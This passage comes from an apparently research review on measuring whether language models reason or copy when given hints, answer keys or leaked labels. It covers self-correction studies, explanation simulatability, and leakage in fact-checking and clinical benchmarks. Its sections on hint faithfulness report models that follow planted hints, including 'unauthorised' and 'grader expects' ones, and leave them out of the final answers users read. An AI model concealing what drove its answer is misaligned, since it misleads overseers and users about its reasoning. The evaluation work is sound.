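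A model could achieve this without assessing the advice, by following it mainly when unsure of its own answer. That would still be useful if the model tended to be less sure when it was wrong. Hu and Qu's small models mostly lacked such a signal. When an answer that the hint overturned was compared with one that it did not, the overturned answer had started with lower confidence only about 62% of the time for the typical model and dataset, against 50% by chance. After switching to a wrong answer, the models gave it a probability of 92% on average.

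Telling a model to think harder may not help either. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) compares groups of simulated peers who were all correct, all wrong or evenly split. Compared with the split groups, unanimous wrong peers did more to overturn a model's correct answers than unanimous correct peers did to fix its wrong ones. Prompts to reason step by step or to reflect before revising did not reliably reduce the harmful changes while keeping the helpful ones.

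### Why is it so hard to beat both sources?

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's help. The published counts imply that CORA's own answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Although the physicians were selective about following CORA, they would have been more accurate if they had copied its answer every time.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concludes that when an AI advises a person, explanations rarely help the team outperform both the person and the AI alone. Part of the difficulty is mathematical, and that part applies equally to a model given an expert's answer.

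Take a yes/no task where the model alone is right 80% of the time and the expert 85%. Suppose that yes- and no-cases are equally common, that each source errs equally often on both, and that the errors are independent. The possible outcomes are:

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 68% | 12% |
| Model wrong | 17% | 3% |

When the expert and the model agree, they are nearly always right, and these correct agreements make up 68% of all cases. When they disagree, the expert is right in 17% of all cases and the model in 12%. If their two answers are the only information available, nothing shows who is right in a given disagreement, so the best rule is to side with the expert every time. That gives 68% + 17% = 85%, which is the expert's own accuracy. Choosing at random when they disagree would give 82.5%.

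The same holds for other accuracies. If the model is right with probability *a* and the expert with probability *q*, then

*q*(1 − *a*) − *a*(1 − *q*) = *q* − *a*.

The left side is how much more often the expert alone is right than the other voter alone is. It is positive whenever the expert is more accurate, so under these assumptions, combining only the two votes cannot beat the better voter.

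The gain depends on the assumptions. With 62% yes-cases, as in the questions Sayin and colleagues used, the best rule is to answer "yes" unless the expert and the model both say "no", and accuracy rises slightly to 86%. The gain can be much larger when both sources make the same kind of mistake. Suppose neither ever misses a yes-case, but the expert wrongly flags 30% of no-cases and the model 40%. Their accuracies are still 85% and 80% if half the cases are yes. If a "yes" requires both votes, only 12% of no-cases are wrongly flagged, and accuracy is 94%.

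Probabilities carry more information than votes, but *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that combining them doesn't guarantee better accuracy either. The theorem applies to sources that give calibrated probabilities, meaning that, for example, 70% of the cases given a 70% probability are yes. Any fixed rule for turning these probabilities into a yes/no answer will in some settings do worse than the least accurate source, unless it essentially always defers to the same one. The theorem doesn't rule out gains in a particular setting, but counting on them requires knowing something about that setting. Peng and colleagues suggest one safe arrangement, in which one source corrects only the other's obvious errors.

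For the model with 80% accuracy, the useful knowledge would be which source is more likely to be wrong about *this* case. Suppose that half the cases are easy for the model, which gets 95% of them right, and half are hard, where it gets 65%. The expert is right about 85% of both. If the model can recognise the hard cases, it should keep its own answer on the easy ones and take the expert's on the rest:

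½ × 95% + ½ × 85% = 90%.

This beats both sources, and the model's acceptance and resistance rates would be 87.5% and about 59%. But the gain disappears if the expert struggles with the same cases, scoring 95% on the easy half and 75% on the hard half. The expert's overall accuracy is still 85%, and the same rule also gives ½ × 95% + ½ × 75% = 85%. Knowing which cases are hard doesn't help here, because the expert is at least as accurate as the model on both halves.

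In 219 decisions, either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. Always taking CORA's answer would have been correct in 171 of these (78%), so the physicians had to exceed that number to beat CORA. They were correct in 141 (64%). Choosing the right answer every time would have brought overall accuracy to 94%, but nobody could be expected to do that with the information the physicians had. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends a more realistic ceiling, the accuracy of someone who combined the physician's and CORA's information as well as possible.

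Claude Sonnet 5 might be more accurate than either the physician or the model alone when the prompt says the physician has a perfect record. With that prompt, it scored 93.5% when the physician was right and 72.2% when the physician was wrong. If the physician were actually right 85% of the time, the model's overall accuracy would be 90.3%, compared with 80.8% for the model alone. It would outperform both for any physician accuracy between about 40% and 92%. This calculation assumes that the physician's mistakes are spread randomly across cases and across the four wrong options. Real physicians' mistakes probably aren't, so the true advantage would be smaller and might disappear.

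Even when a model does much better with help than alone, nearly all of the gain can come from copying. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) gave the small model Mistral worked solutions from Llama 3.2 for 500 arithmetic problems, and Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Llama 3.2 scored 83.8% by itself, only 7 problems fewer, and that difference could easily be chance. When Llama 3.2 was given Mistral's solutions, its accuracy fell to 67.4%.

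### An answer key that decides when to stop

Labels can inflate a score without appearing in the prompt, as happened in early research on *self-correction*, in which a model answers a question, reviews its answer and tries again. Several papers reported large gains. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced some of these gains to software that compared each answer with the correct label, stopped if they matched and otherwise made the model try again.

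Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the label, allowing at most two rounds of correction. On CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, GPT-3.5 started at 75.8% accuracy. When they used the label to decide when to stop, accuracy rose to 89.7%. Without the label, it fell to 38.1% after one round, so the model must have abandoned about half of its right answers or more. A second round raised accuracy only to 41.8%.

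The label helped in two ways. It protected every right answer, so that the resistance rate was 100% whatever the model would have done. It also revealed that an answer was wrong, which is valuable when only four options remain. A program that knows nothing about the questions could exploit this too. After GPT-3.5's first answers, 24.2% of the questions are still wrong. A blind guess among the four remaining options fixes a quarter of them, and another among the last three fixes a third of what is left:

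75.8% + 24.2% × (¼ + ¾ × ⅓) = 87.9%.

By this report's calculation, guessing accounts for 12.1 of the 13.9 points that GPT-3.5 gained. GPT-4 rose from 82.0% to 85.5% on 200 of the questions, but blind guesses would have brought it to 91%.

Guessing can't explain the gains on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with numerical answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the label, so it did solve some problems on a later attempt. But a user with no answer key would not know which attempt to keep. Without the label, accuracy fell to 74.7%.

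Reitich later worked out what the published totals imply for GPT-4 on 200 of these problems. With the label, it went from 191 right answers to 195, and since right answers could not change, it must have fixed exactly four wrong ones. Without the label, it fell from 191 to 183 after one round. It could have fixed none and made 8 new errors, fixed 9 and made 17 new errors, or done anything in between. Accuracy before and after a hint is ambiguous in the same way, so the researcher needs to record each case's answer under both prompts.

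Huang and colleagues found that other gains came from comparisons with weak baselines. In one popular method, several copies of a model debate their answers. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, but a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. In another case, the request for a revision described the task more fully than the original prompt had. Once they put the full description in the first prompt, revising lowered the score from 81.8 to 75.1.

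A test that gives a model the correct answer can still be informative if the model fails. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) runs such a test on small models, checking whether they can find and repair errors in their reasoning when given the answer. A model that can't do this with the answer is unlikely to do it without, but success would be little evidence that it can correct itself unaided.

### Can models correct themselves now?

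The title of Huang and colleagues' paper is too strong for 2026, but the problem remains. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, reports substantial gains, particularly on complex tasks with several steps. Methods that consulted outside sources improved results more consistently than those that relied on the model alone.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found much more mixed results across 29 open models. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Losses were most common on yes/no questions about a passage, where 20 of 28 models got worse. One of the largest gains was on GSM8K, where Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, even though it changed 19% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones. Its first score was very low for such problems, so the second attempt may mostly have made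 up for a poor first prompt.

Some apparent self-correction may just be the model answering the question again. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared models that revised an earlier answer with models that answered without seeing it. On four-option maths questions, four of five models did about equally well either way, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse when revising. The newer GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2% to 83.1% when it revised. Non-expert crowdworkers took the same two steps and improved from 83% to 88% on average. The instructions presented the earlier answer as another annotator's, which may have made models more likely to change it.

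Tao and colleagues also told the models whether their first answer was right, without revealing the correct option, and compared the results with guessing at random among the other three options. Guessing would fix 33.3% of the wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 37.2%, and GPT-4o fixed 33.4%, about the same as guessing. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B fixed about 17%, presumably because they often repeated the answer they had just been told was wrong.

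The results for recent frontier models are more encouraging, but uneven. In *SIRIS* (2026), models judged whether a recommendation still held when the simulator behind it contained errors, and then reviewed their own answers. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 answers and introduced 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, so the review changed many of its answers but produced a net gain of only two correct ones.

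Review by a different model may improve accuracy more than self-review. In a test on 100 problems in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a reviewer from another model family raised accuracy by 12 points, while self-review raised it by 6. The 6-point gain could have been chance, and so could the difference between the two gains. The self-reviewing model rejected 85% of its wrong answers but also 35% of its right ones. More rounds of correction seem to add little. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), which trains a system to step in where a model's reasoning goes wrong, the first correction produced most of the improvement.

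Self-correction without labels at least tests the model under the conditions it will face when nobody has an answer key. Labels can still legitimately be used beforehand, if what the system learns from them carries over to new cases. For example, Zhang trained a small classifier, called a gate, on examples with known answers. For a new question, the gate uses only signs such as the model's confidence in its first answer to determine whether to request a revision.

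The gate's best results look like a genuine gain. On the yes/no questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% when it kept all its first answers, 72.3% when it revised them all, and 86.0% with the gate. Comparing the gate with both simple policies is essential because revising alone can account for most of a gain. The gate raised Llama-3.1-8B to 43.6% on GSM8K, only 0.6 points more than always revising. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on a test of causal reasoning, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and the gate blocked the entire improvement.

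Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that the training and test questions were separate in every case. Even a clean split would only test performance on new cases of the same kind. Reitich measured how often a model corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones on one set of arithmetic problems, and these rates predicted its accuracy well on a new set from the same generator. Predictions from the overall rates could be inaccurate when the mix of simple and complex problems changed, but using separate rates for each level of complexity reduced the average error.

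## Can the model's explanation show whether it reasoned or copied?

A model's explanation doesn't reliably show whether it reasoned or copied its answer. In the vitamin C question, a model could copy "yes" from the physician and then justify it by comparing 2.4% with 10.1%, because both figures are in the prompt. That explanation would make it look as if the model had used the abstract. Models can also justify wrong answers, as GPT-4o did in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

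*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compares models' explanations of how persuasive images are, written with and without the correct label in the prompt. When a model reached the correct verdict without the label, its two explanations were about 92% similar on average. This is limited evidence that the explanations were alike, because one of the two similarity measures also gives high scores to very different explanations. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy et al., 2022) used that measure to compare generated explanations with human ones. A generator that saw the whole case scored 0.888, compared with 0.865 for one that saw only the label.

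Justifications written after the fact can also mislead models that grade answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tests this with 84 correct and 96 incorrect answers to questions about images. As controls, similar to placebo prompts, some judges received a vacuous or unrelated explanation instead of one that fitted the item.

People have the same weakness. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated. The paper argues that a plausible explanation shows that a model can write explanations, which is useful, but doesn't show what produced the decision.

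### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

A stricter test is whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer, a property called *simulatability*. However, an explanation that says only "the answer is B" makes prediction easy without explaining anything. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score that tries to correct for this. In their paper, "leakage" means that the explanation gives away the model's own answer, whether or not that answer matches the reference label.

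The observer is usually a second language model, trained to predict the first one's answers. The score takes four steps:

1. The observer predicts the answer from the case alone.
2. It predicts the answer from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, the explanation counts as leaking.
3. It predicts the answer from the case and the explanation together. The gain for that item is +1 if this prediction is right and the one from the case alone was wrong, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise.
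4. The researcher averages the gains separately for leaking and non-leaking items, then takes the plain average of the two results.

An invented example with 100 items shows the effect of the last step:

| Explanations | Items | Right from the case alone | Right from case and explanation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 52 | 76 | +30 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 11 | −5 points |
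| All | 100 | 64 | 87 | +23 points |

The explanations raise the observer's accuracy by 23 points overall, but the adjusted score is only (30 − 5) / 2 = 12.5. The non-leaking explanations lowered accuracy by 5 points, and they count for half of the score although they make up only a fifth of the items.

An explanation can lower the score by pointing to the wrong answer. In one question used by Hase and colleagues, the correct answer to when people buy more products is "economic boom". A human explained this with the words "being able to use", which was one of the other options, and the observer's prediction went from right to wrong.

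Human explanations scored 14.7 points on a set of everyday-knowledge questions and 4.3 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Hase and colleagues also compared models that saw the answer before explaining it with models that explained from the case alone. On the sentence task, a model that saw its answer first scored 4.3, while an otherwise similar model that did not scored −15.8.

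That ranking makes sense for a measure of how well explanations match answers, since an explanation written without the answer may support a different answer. But a model that copied the physician's answer and then justified it could also score well, so a high score can't show that the reasoning came before the answer.

### What if nearly every explanation gives the answer away?

Hase and colleagues estimated that about 85% of the human explanations in one dataset leaked the answer, and about 97% in the other. They do not think that leaking makes an explanation bad. For example, a comparison of 2.4% with 10.1% gives away the answer that vitamin C works, but it is also a good reason for that answer. Crowdworkers rated explanations slightly higher when the observer could tell the answer from them, and whether the observer could do so predicted the ratings better than any other measure of the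 observer's success.

However, the averaging is noisy when most explanations leak. If 97 of 100 explanations leak, the other three determine half of the score, and a single changed prediction among them moves it by about 17 points. A larger dataset reduces this noise but doesn't fix a more serious problem. The observer can read the answer from a leaking explanation, so the gain mostly reflects how hard the answer was to predict from the case. "The answer is B" would therefore produce about the same gain as a careful argument for B.

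In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) argue that the problem arises when the observer can see the explanation during the test, because genuine and trivial explanations can both encode the answer. Sia and colleagues cite them in warning that heavy leakage may prevent the averaging from working, and their own results suggest that it can. On a task of judging whether a sentence fits an image, explanations generated from the sentence, the image and the label scored 4.7 points. Explanations generated from the label alone, which could not have used the sentence or image, scored 6.8.

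Pruthi and colleagues therefore show explanations to the observer, a student model, only during training. The student learns from a teacher's answers, with or without explanations, and then predicts the teacher's answers to new cases without seeing any explanations. In one test, the teachers were people who had classified film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the words that supported their verdict. With 600 training reviews, the student matched their verdicts 75.5% of the time without the highlights and 81.5% with them. Without highlights, it needed 1,200 reviews to reach 81.1%. Another way of training on the same highlights gave 75.2% with 600 reviews, so the result depends on how the student learns.

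The two kinds of test can disagree. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) finds that some explanations help a judge who reads them but not a student trained on them. These were mainly templated lists of the most influential parts of the input. The student test is harder to pass by giving answers away, but it evaluates a whole set of explanations and doesn't show whether the model copied in a particular case.

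### Where does a reasoning trace first state the answer?

Many recent models write a long *reasoning trace* before their final answer. A second model given the trace may follow its reasoning or copy its conclusion. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases by finding the point where the trace first states the correct answer.

Cheng and colleagues had three stronger models write reasoning traces, then cut each trace into ten pieces. Four weaker models tried the same problems with the first piece, then the first two, and so on, either answering immediately or continuing the reasoning first. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the weaker models scored between 16% and 46% on their own. With complete traces, they came within 0.2 points of the stronger models on average.

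The table shows how often a weaker model's first correct answer came before the trace had stated the answer. It covers only problems that the stronger model solved and the weaker model got right at least once.

| Test | Had to answer immediately | Could continue reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 5.5% | 88.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions) | 64.4% | not given |
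| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 40.1% | 77.1% |

When the weaker models had to answer AIME problems immediately, nearly all of the benefit came from the stated answer. If anything, the 5.5% figure is slightly low, because Cheng and colleagues counted the answer as stated once the right number appeared anywhere in the trace, even as part of another calculation.

The 88.1% includes problems that the weaker models could solve without a trace, so it is weaker evidence that unfinished reasoning helps than it first appears. Cheng and colleagues also found 494 cases in which the weaker model failed without a trace but succeeded with a partial trace that didn't yet state the answer. Almost exactly half of these partial traces offered a general approach, and nearly all the others gave intermediate results. These cases are better evidence, although a model that gets several attempts at a problem will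 sometimes succeed by luck.

The other two tests show why it is important to look for more than the full answer. On MMLU-Pro, the weaker models could often choose the right option from their own knowledge. In ZebraLogic, the answer is a table with many entries. Models that had to answer immediately had seen an average of 82.8% of the correct entries when they first got the whole table right, compared with 37.7% for models that could continue reasoning.

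Researchers could use the same method to separate reasoning from copying in Lopez and colleagues' simulated consultations. They could cut off the expert's reasoning just before it first names the correct diagnosis and measure how much of the 20-point gain remains.

### How often do models mention a hint?

When a hint changes a model's answer, the explanation might mention the hint. Anthropic tested this in 2025 with six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each kind of hint. Every hint pointed to a wrong option, so the study cannot measure selective reliance.

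The hints moved answers to the wrong option in 20.2% of runs for the least affected model, MiniMax-M2.5, and 44.6% for the most affected, Qwen3.5-27B. Young then searched these changed answers for words related to the hint. On average, the words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final texts, which are what a user normally reads.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gives the combinations for 10,506 answers that followed the hint:

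| | Final text mentions the hint | Final text does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

A researcher who reads only the final text would therefore miss most of the mentions. But the keyword lists included "expert", "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can appear in reasoning unrelated to a hint. Reasoning traces are also much longer than final texts, so they are more likely to contain a keyword by accident. Young had recorded the models' reasoning on the same questions without hints, and searching it for the same keywords would show how many matches are accidental.

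### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

The measured rate also depends on how the researcher decides whether a text acknowledges the hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 changed answers. A keyword search found that 74.4% acknowledged the hint. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the texts that had no keyword match raised the rate to 82.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged every text, the rate was 69.7%.

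The keyword figure may be wrong. The rates that Young reports for each model do average to about 74%, but those for each kind of hint average to about 82%. This doesn't affect the comparison between the other two methods, whose totals are consistent:

| What the hint said | Keywords, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
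| The question's metadata contains this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The gap is largest for the professor hint, which is most like a physician's opinion. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was only 0.06 for this hint. In 883 cases the keyword-and-panel method found an acknowledgement and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, while the reverse happened twice.

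The two methods largely measured different things. Under the keyword-and-panel method, any text with a keyword match passed automatically, so a passing mention of the professor was enough. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning *depended* on the professor's view to reach its answer. The choice of method also changed how the 12 models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first with keywords and the panel but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, and OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third.

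A judge's opinion about whether an answer depended on the hint is less useful for studying copying than it seems. All of these answers switched to the hinted option when Young added the hint, and that switch is better evidence of dependence than anything in the text. When the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, finds no dependence in the reasoning, the text probably omits the hint's influence.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) argues that a reasoning trace that doesn't mention the hint does not necessarily misrepresent how the model reached its answer. In some settings, giving models more room to reason raised the rate of mentions to as much as 90%. Many of the supposedly unfaithful traces also counted as faithful under other tests, such as corrupting the reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

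### Do models mention helpful hints less often?

How a model responds to wrong hints may be a poor guide to how it responds to correct labels, where copying inflates the score most. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles with a hint that always pointed to option A, which was right for 146 puzzles and wrong for 299. In one version a user tentatively suggested A, and in the other a developer's note stated that A was correct.

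| Hint | Mentioned when right | Mentioned when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 4.1% | 29.8% |
| Developer's note | 1.4% | 94.6% |

The difference is large, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 used the correct hints without mentioning them. It solved 444 of the 445 puzzles without a hint, so it rarely needed one. A wrong hint also contradicts the answer the model has worked out, which gives it something to discuss. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the developer's note in 30 of the 31 cases where the note changed its correct answer to A.

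Cornish and Rogers reply that a model that ignores a hint has still chosen to ignore it and should report that choice. This seems too demanding, because no explanation can list everything that made no difference. Their evidence on rechecking is more convincing. Without a hint, DeepSeek-R1 double-checked its work or considered alternatives in about 62% of the puzzles. With the developer's note, this fell to 45.2% when the note was right and rose to 99.7% when it was wrong. The correct note therefore seems to have affected how the model worked, although only two of the 146 explanations mentioned it.

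A better test of helpful hints uses questions that the model gets wrong on its own. The researcher adds a correct hint and counts how many of the newly correct answers come with an explanation that mentions it. The model might have corrected some of these answers anyway, and in those cases its explanation wouldn't be expected to mention the hint. The researcher can estimate how many such cases there are by asking the same questions again without the hint.

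In tests of this kind on 30 models, with questions ranging up to graduate-level science, every model acknowledged the correct hints it followed less often than the wrong ones. The median gap was 34 percentage points. Excluding questions that a model got right at least once in several attempts without a hint reduced the median gap to 19 points, but every model still had a gap. Many of the models got few questions wrong without a hint, so the sizes of their individual gaps are uncertain.

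An explanation that doesn't mention a hint is therefore weak evidence that the model worked independently. In a study where every physician's label is correct, we would expect a model that solved the cases itself never to mention the physician in its explanations, but a model that copied the labels might not mention the physician either.

### Using explanations with the answer-based controls

Explanations are most useful for questions that the answers leave open. Comparing answers with and without a wrong hint can show that the hint changed an answer, but not whether it changed how the model read the case. In its explanation for one of Cornish and Rogers' puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 correctly worked out which bird was second from the right, noticed that the developer's note disagreed, and gave the note's answer anyway. The hint had therefore overridden a sound reading of the clues. If the model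 had misread the clues in its explanation in a way that led to the note's answer, the hint might have distorted the reading itself.

Explanations can also reveal an effect when the answer has no room to change. Accuracy was already close to 100%, so answer-based controls would have found almost no effect of the correct developer's notes, and the change in rechecking was visible only in the text. A measure based on explanations needs the same controls as accuracy, including a no-hint baseline and preferably a placebo note that contains no answer.

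A researcher can also use the explanation to choose which part of the case to change, as Sia and colleagues did in their test. If a model accepts the sentence "The dog is barking at the girl" and the explanation is that a dog is an animal, the model should also accept "The animal is barking at the girl". They automated this rewriting and checked whether the model's new answers fitted the explanations. Explanations generated from the whole case scored 0.126, and those generated from the label alone scored −0.245, so this test ranked them correctly where leakage-adjusted simulatability had not. The test depends on the quality of the rewriting and on the explanation being specific enough to imply a new answer.

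The same approach would work with a hint in the prompt. If a model agrees with the physician about vitamin C and cites the two rates in the abstract, we can change those rates and run it again. If the answer stays the same, the rates did not decide it, even if they fitted the explanation well.

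## How do expert labels reach the model when nobody states them?

The controls described so far change a hint that the researcher deliberately put in the prompt. An expert's answer can also appear in the material the model is asked to judge, such as web pages about a claim or a description of a patient. The answer is then present in every condition, including the no-hint baseline, so comparing conditions will not reveal the leak.

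In automated fact-checking, models often receive web pages that repeat a fact-checker's verdict or that appeared after the claim. In medicine, the description of a case often comes from notes that a doctor wrote after learning the diagnosis. Both are label leakage, because a model would not have this information when assessing a new claim or a new patient.

### Verdicts in the evidence

*Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) illustrates the problem with a false claim that producing the COVID-19 vaccine could mean killing 500,000 sharks. Credible sources would probably have reported this if it were true, but because it was false, nobody had a reason to write that making the vaccine would not kill sharks. Fact-checkers later published an article refuting the claim by showing that it rested on a false assumption.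 A search today can find that article, which did not exist when the claim was made.

Glockner and colleagues therefore set two requirements for evidence. It must be *unleaked*, meaning it contains no information that existed only after someone verified the claim, and it must be *sufficient* to justify the verdict. None of the ten datasets of real-world misinformation they surveyed met both. The requirements are hard to meet together because removing the fact-checkers' articles often removes the only evidence against a claim. In a sample of 75 false claims, fact-checkers had found evidence that directly contradicted only 20.

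One measurement of this leakage used MultiFC, a large dataset that pairs claims with Google search results. An automatic search for fact-checkers' web addresses and typical phrases flagged leaked evidence for 69.7% of 16,244 misinformation claims. A manual check found leaked evidence for 97 of 100 flagged claims and 32 of 100 unflagged ones. Combining these figures gives an estimate that about 77% of the claims had leaked evidence (0.697 × 97% + 0.303 × 32%). In one case, the leak was a Pinterest page that introduced a story about the singer Merle Haggard's estate with the words "Fake news reports".

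Glockner and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict the verdicts of the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. It was right 51.9% of the time when given the claim and the search results, and 51.3% when given only the search results. A model that does almost as well without the claim is probably getting the verdict from the evidence, although search results often repeat the claim too. With search results alone, BERT was right on 59.2% of the claims with flagged leaks and 23.0% of those without. The two groups contained different claims, but leaked evidence also affected the model's performance when the researchers tested it on the same claims with and without that evidence.

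### Evidence that appeared after the claim

Web pages can leak the answer without mentioning a fact-checker, by reporting what happened after the claim. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured this on AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims with evidence from the web. They removed pages from fact-checking sites and tried to date each remaining page. They then had the model Qwen3-14B judge 2,513 claims as supported or refuted, once with evidence from any date and once with only the evidence they could date to the day of the claim or earlier.

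| Claims | Number | Accuracy, dated pre-claim evidence only | Accuracy, evidence from any date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-claim evidence found | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 points |
| Some pre-claim evidence found | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 points |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 points |

For the claims in the first row, the date-limited prompt contained no evidence, so the 9-point gap includes the benefit of having any evidence. Only the second row compares prompts that both contained evidence, and Lu and Setiawan call its 3.1-point gap strict hindsight. They present this as part of the 6.3 points, but it applies to only 46% of the claims, so it contributes 0.46 × 3.1, or about 1.4 points, to the overall gap. The 3.1 points are also an upper bound, because the date-limited prompts left out pages of unknown date as well.

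Of the evidence in the unrestricted prompts, 7.7% was reliably dated after the claim. Another 20.2% had no date, and 40.1% was dated only by an archive copy made after the claim, which doesn't show when the page first appeared. The date limit removed all three groups, or 68% of the evidence, although only the first was certainly published after the claim.

On QuanTemp++, a dataset of claims about numbers, the gap was only 0.05 points. About 91% of the evidence passed the date limit, and 70% of the claims kept the same evidence, so the two prompts were usually identical. The share of evidence that was certainly late, 5.8%, was not much lower than on AVeriTeC. The datasets differ much more in how many pages have no usable date, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the AVeriTeC gap comes from hindsight and how much from missing evidence.

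### Case descriptions written after the diagnosis

Ramadan and colleagues found leakage in diagnostic codes that hospitals finalise after discharge. Leakage in a written case description is harder to recognise. Researchers who test models on diagnosis often build their cases from discharge summaries. Doctors write these summaries at the end of a hospital stay, when they know which of the patient's complaints mattered.

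Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, studied this with the records of 27,489 emergency admissions to a US hospital. For 1,053 of these patients, they had four language models choose the main diagnosis from 50 groups, using three descriptions of the same admission:

- The *presentation-time record* contained the main complaint and vital signs noted on arrival, plus the patient's earlier medical history.
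- The *benchmark-style summary* was a language model's account of the case. It followed the instructions of an existing benchmark and had passed a check for stated diagnoses.
- The *discharge history* was the part of the discharge summary that precedes the physical examination.

| Test | Presentation-time record | Benchmark-style summary | Discharge history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models | 25.4% | 39.7% | 45.3% |
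| The same, with diagnosis names deleted | 21.4% | 36.1% | 41.7% |
| The same four models on 1,091 other patients | 25.0% | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Six models that could also order tests | 30.7% | 37.9% | 43.2% |

Deleting the names of diagnoses lowered every score by about 4 points and left the gaps almost unchanged. Writing style explains little of the difference either, since rewriting the presentation-time record as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. With a differently worded prompt, though, one model's advantage from the discharge history shrank from 20.7 points to 7.1.

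Zhu, Li and Mao call the gap an upper bound on hindsight and explain why with an invented patient. A 68-year-old woman arrives at the emergency department, where staff record her complaint as "weakness". A summary based on her discharge record mentions two days of black, tarry stools and daily ibuprofen, which point to bleeding in the gut. She may have told the first doctor about both, and then a fair test should include them. Alternatively, the discharge record may mention them only because the bleeding had since been found. The hospital's data contain no notes from the first bedside conversation, so the gap combines hindsight with information any doctor could have obtained by asking.

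The summary's advantage over the presentation-time record was largest for conditions that doctors usually confirm with a scan or a procedure, such as intestinal obstruction (48 points) and abdominal hernia (45 points). The summary had no such advantage for headache. Hindsight would produce this pattern, but the pattern could also arise without it. When the diagnosis is "headache", the complaint on arrival already gives the answer, and a longer description adds little.

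Benchmark designers have worried more about leakage through simulated test results. When a model orders a test that the patient never had, a second model often invents the result, and this second model has usually been given the diagnosis. Zhu, Li and Mao found that giving five such simulators the diagnosis made their laboratory results at most 1.4 points more revealing. In a small exploratory analysis, however, a simulator with the full record raised the score of a model that relied on laboratory results.

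The six models that could order tests ranked almost the same whichever description they read. A benchmark with this kind of leakage may therefore still show which model is better, even though it exaggerates how well they would do with real patients. Lopez and colleagues used published hospital cases, which authors normally write after learning the diagnosis, so the same caution probably applies to their no-hint baseline.

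### Blocking websites and removing verdicts

The simplest remedy for leakage in fact-checking is to exclude the fact-checkers' websites. Glockner and colleagues found that leaks remain, because other organisations check the same claims or repeat the verdict, for example on Pinterest. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) points out that even the sources fact-checkers relied on can indirectly reveal the answer.

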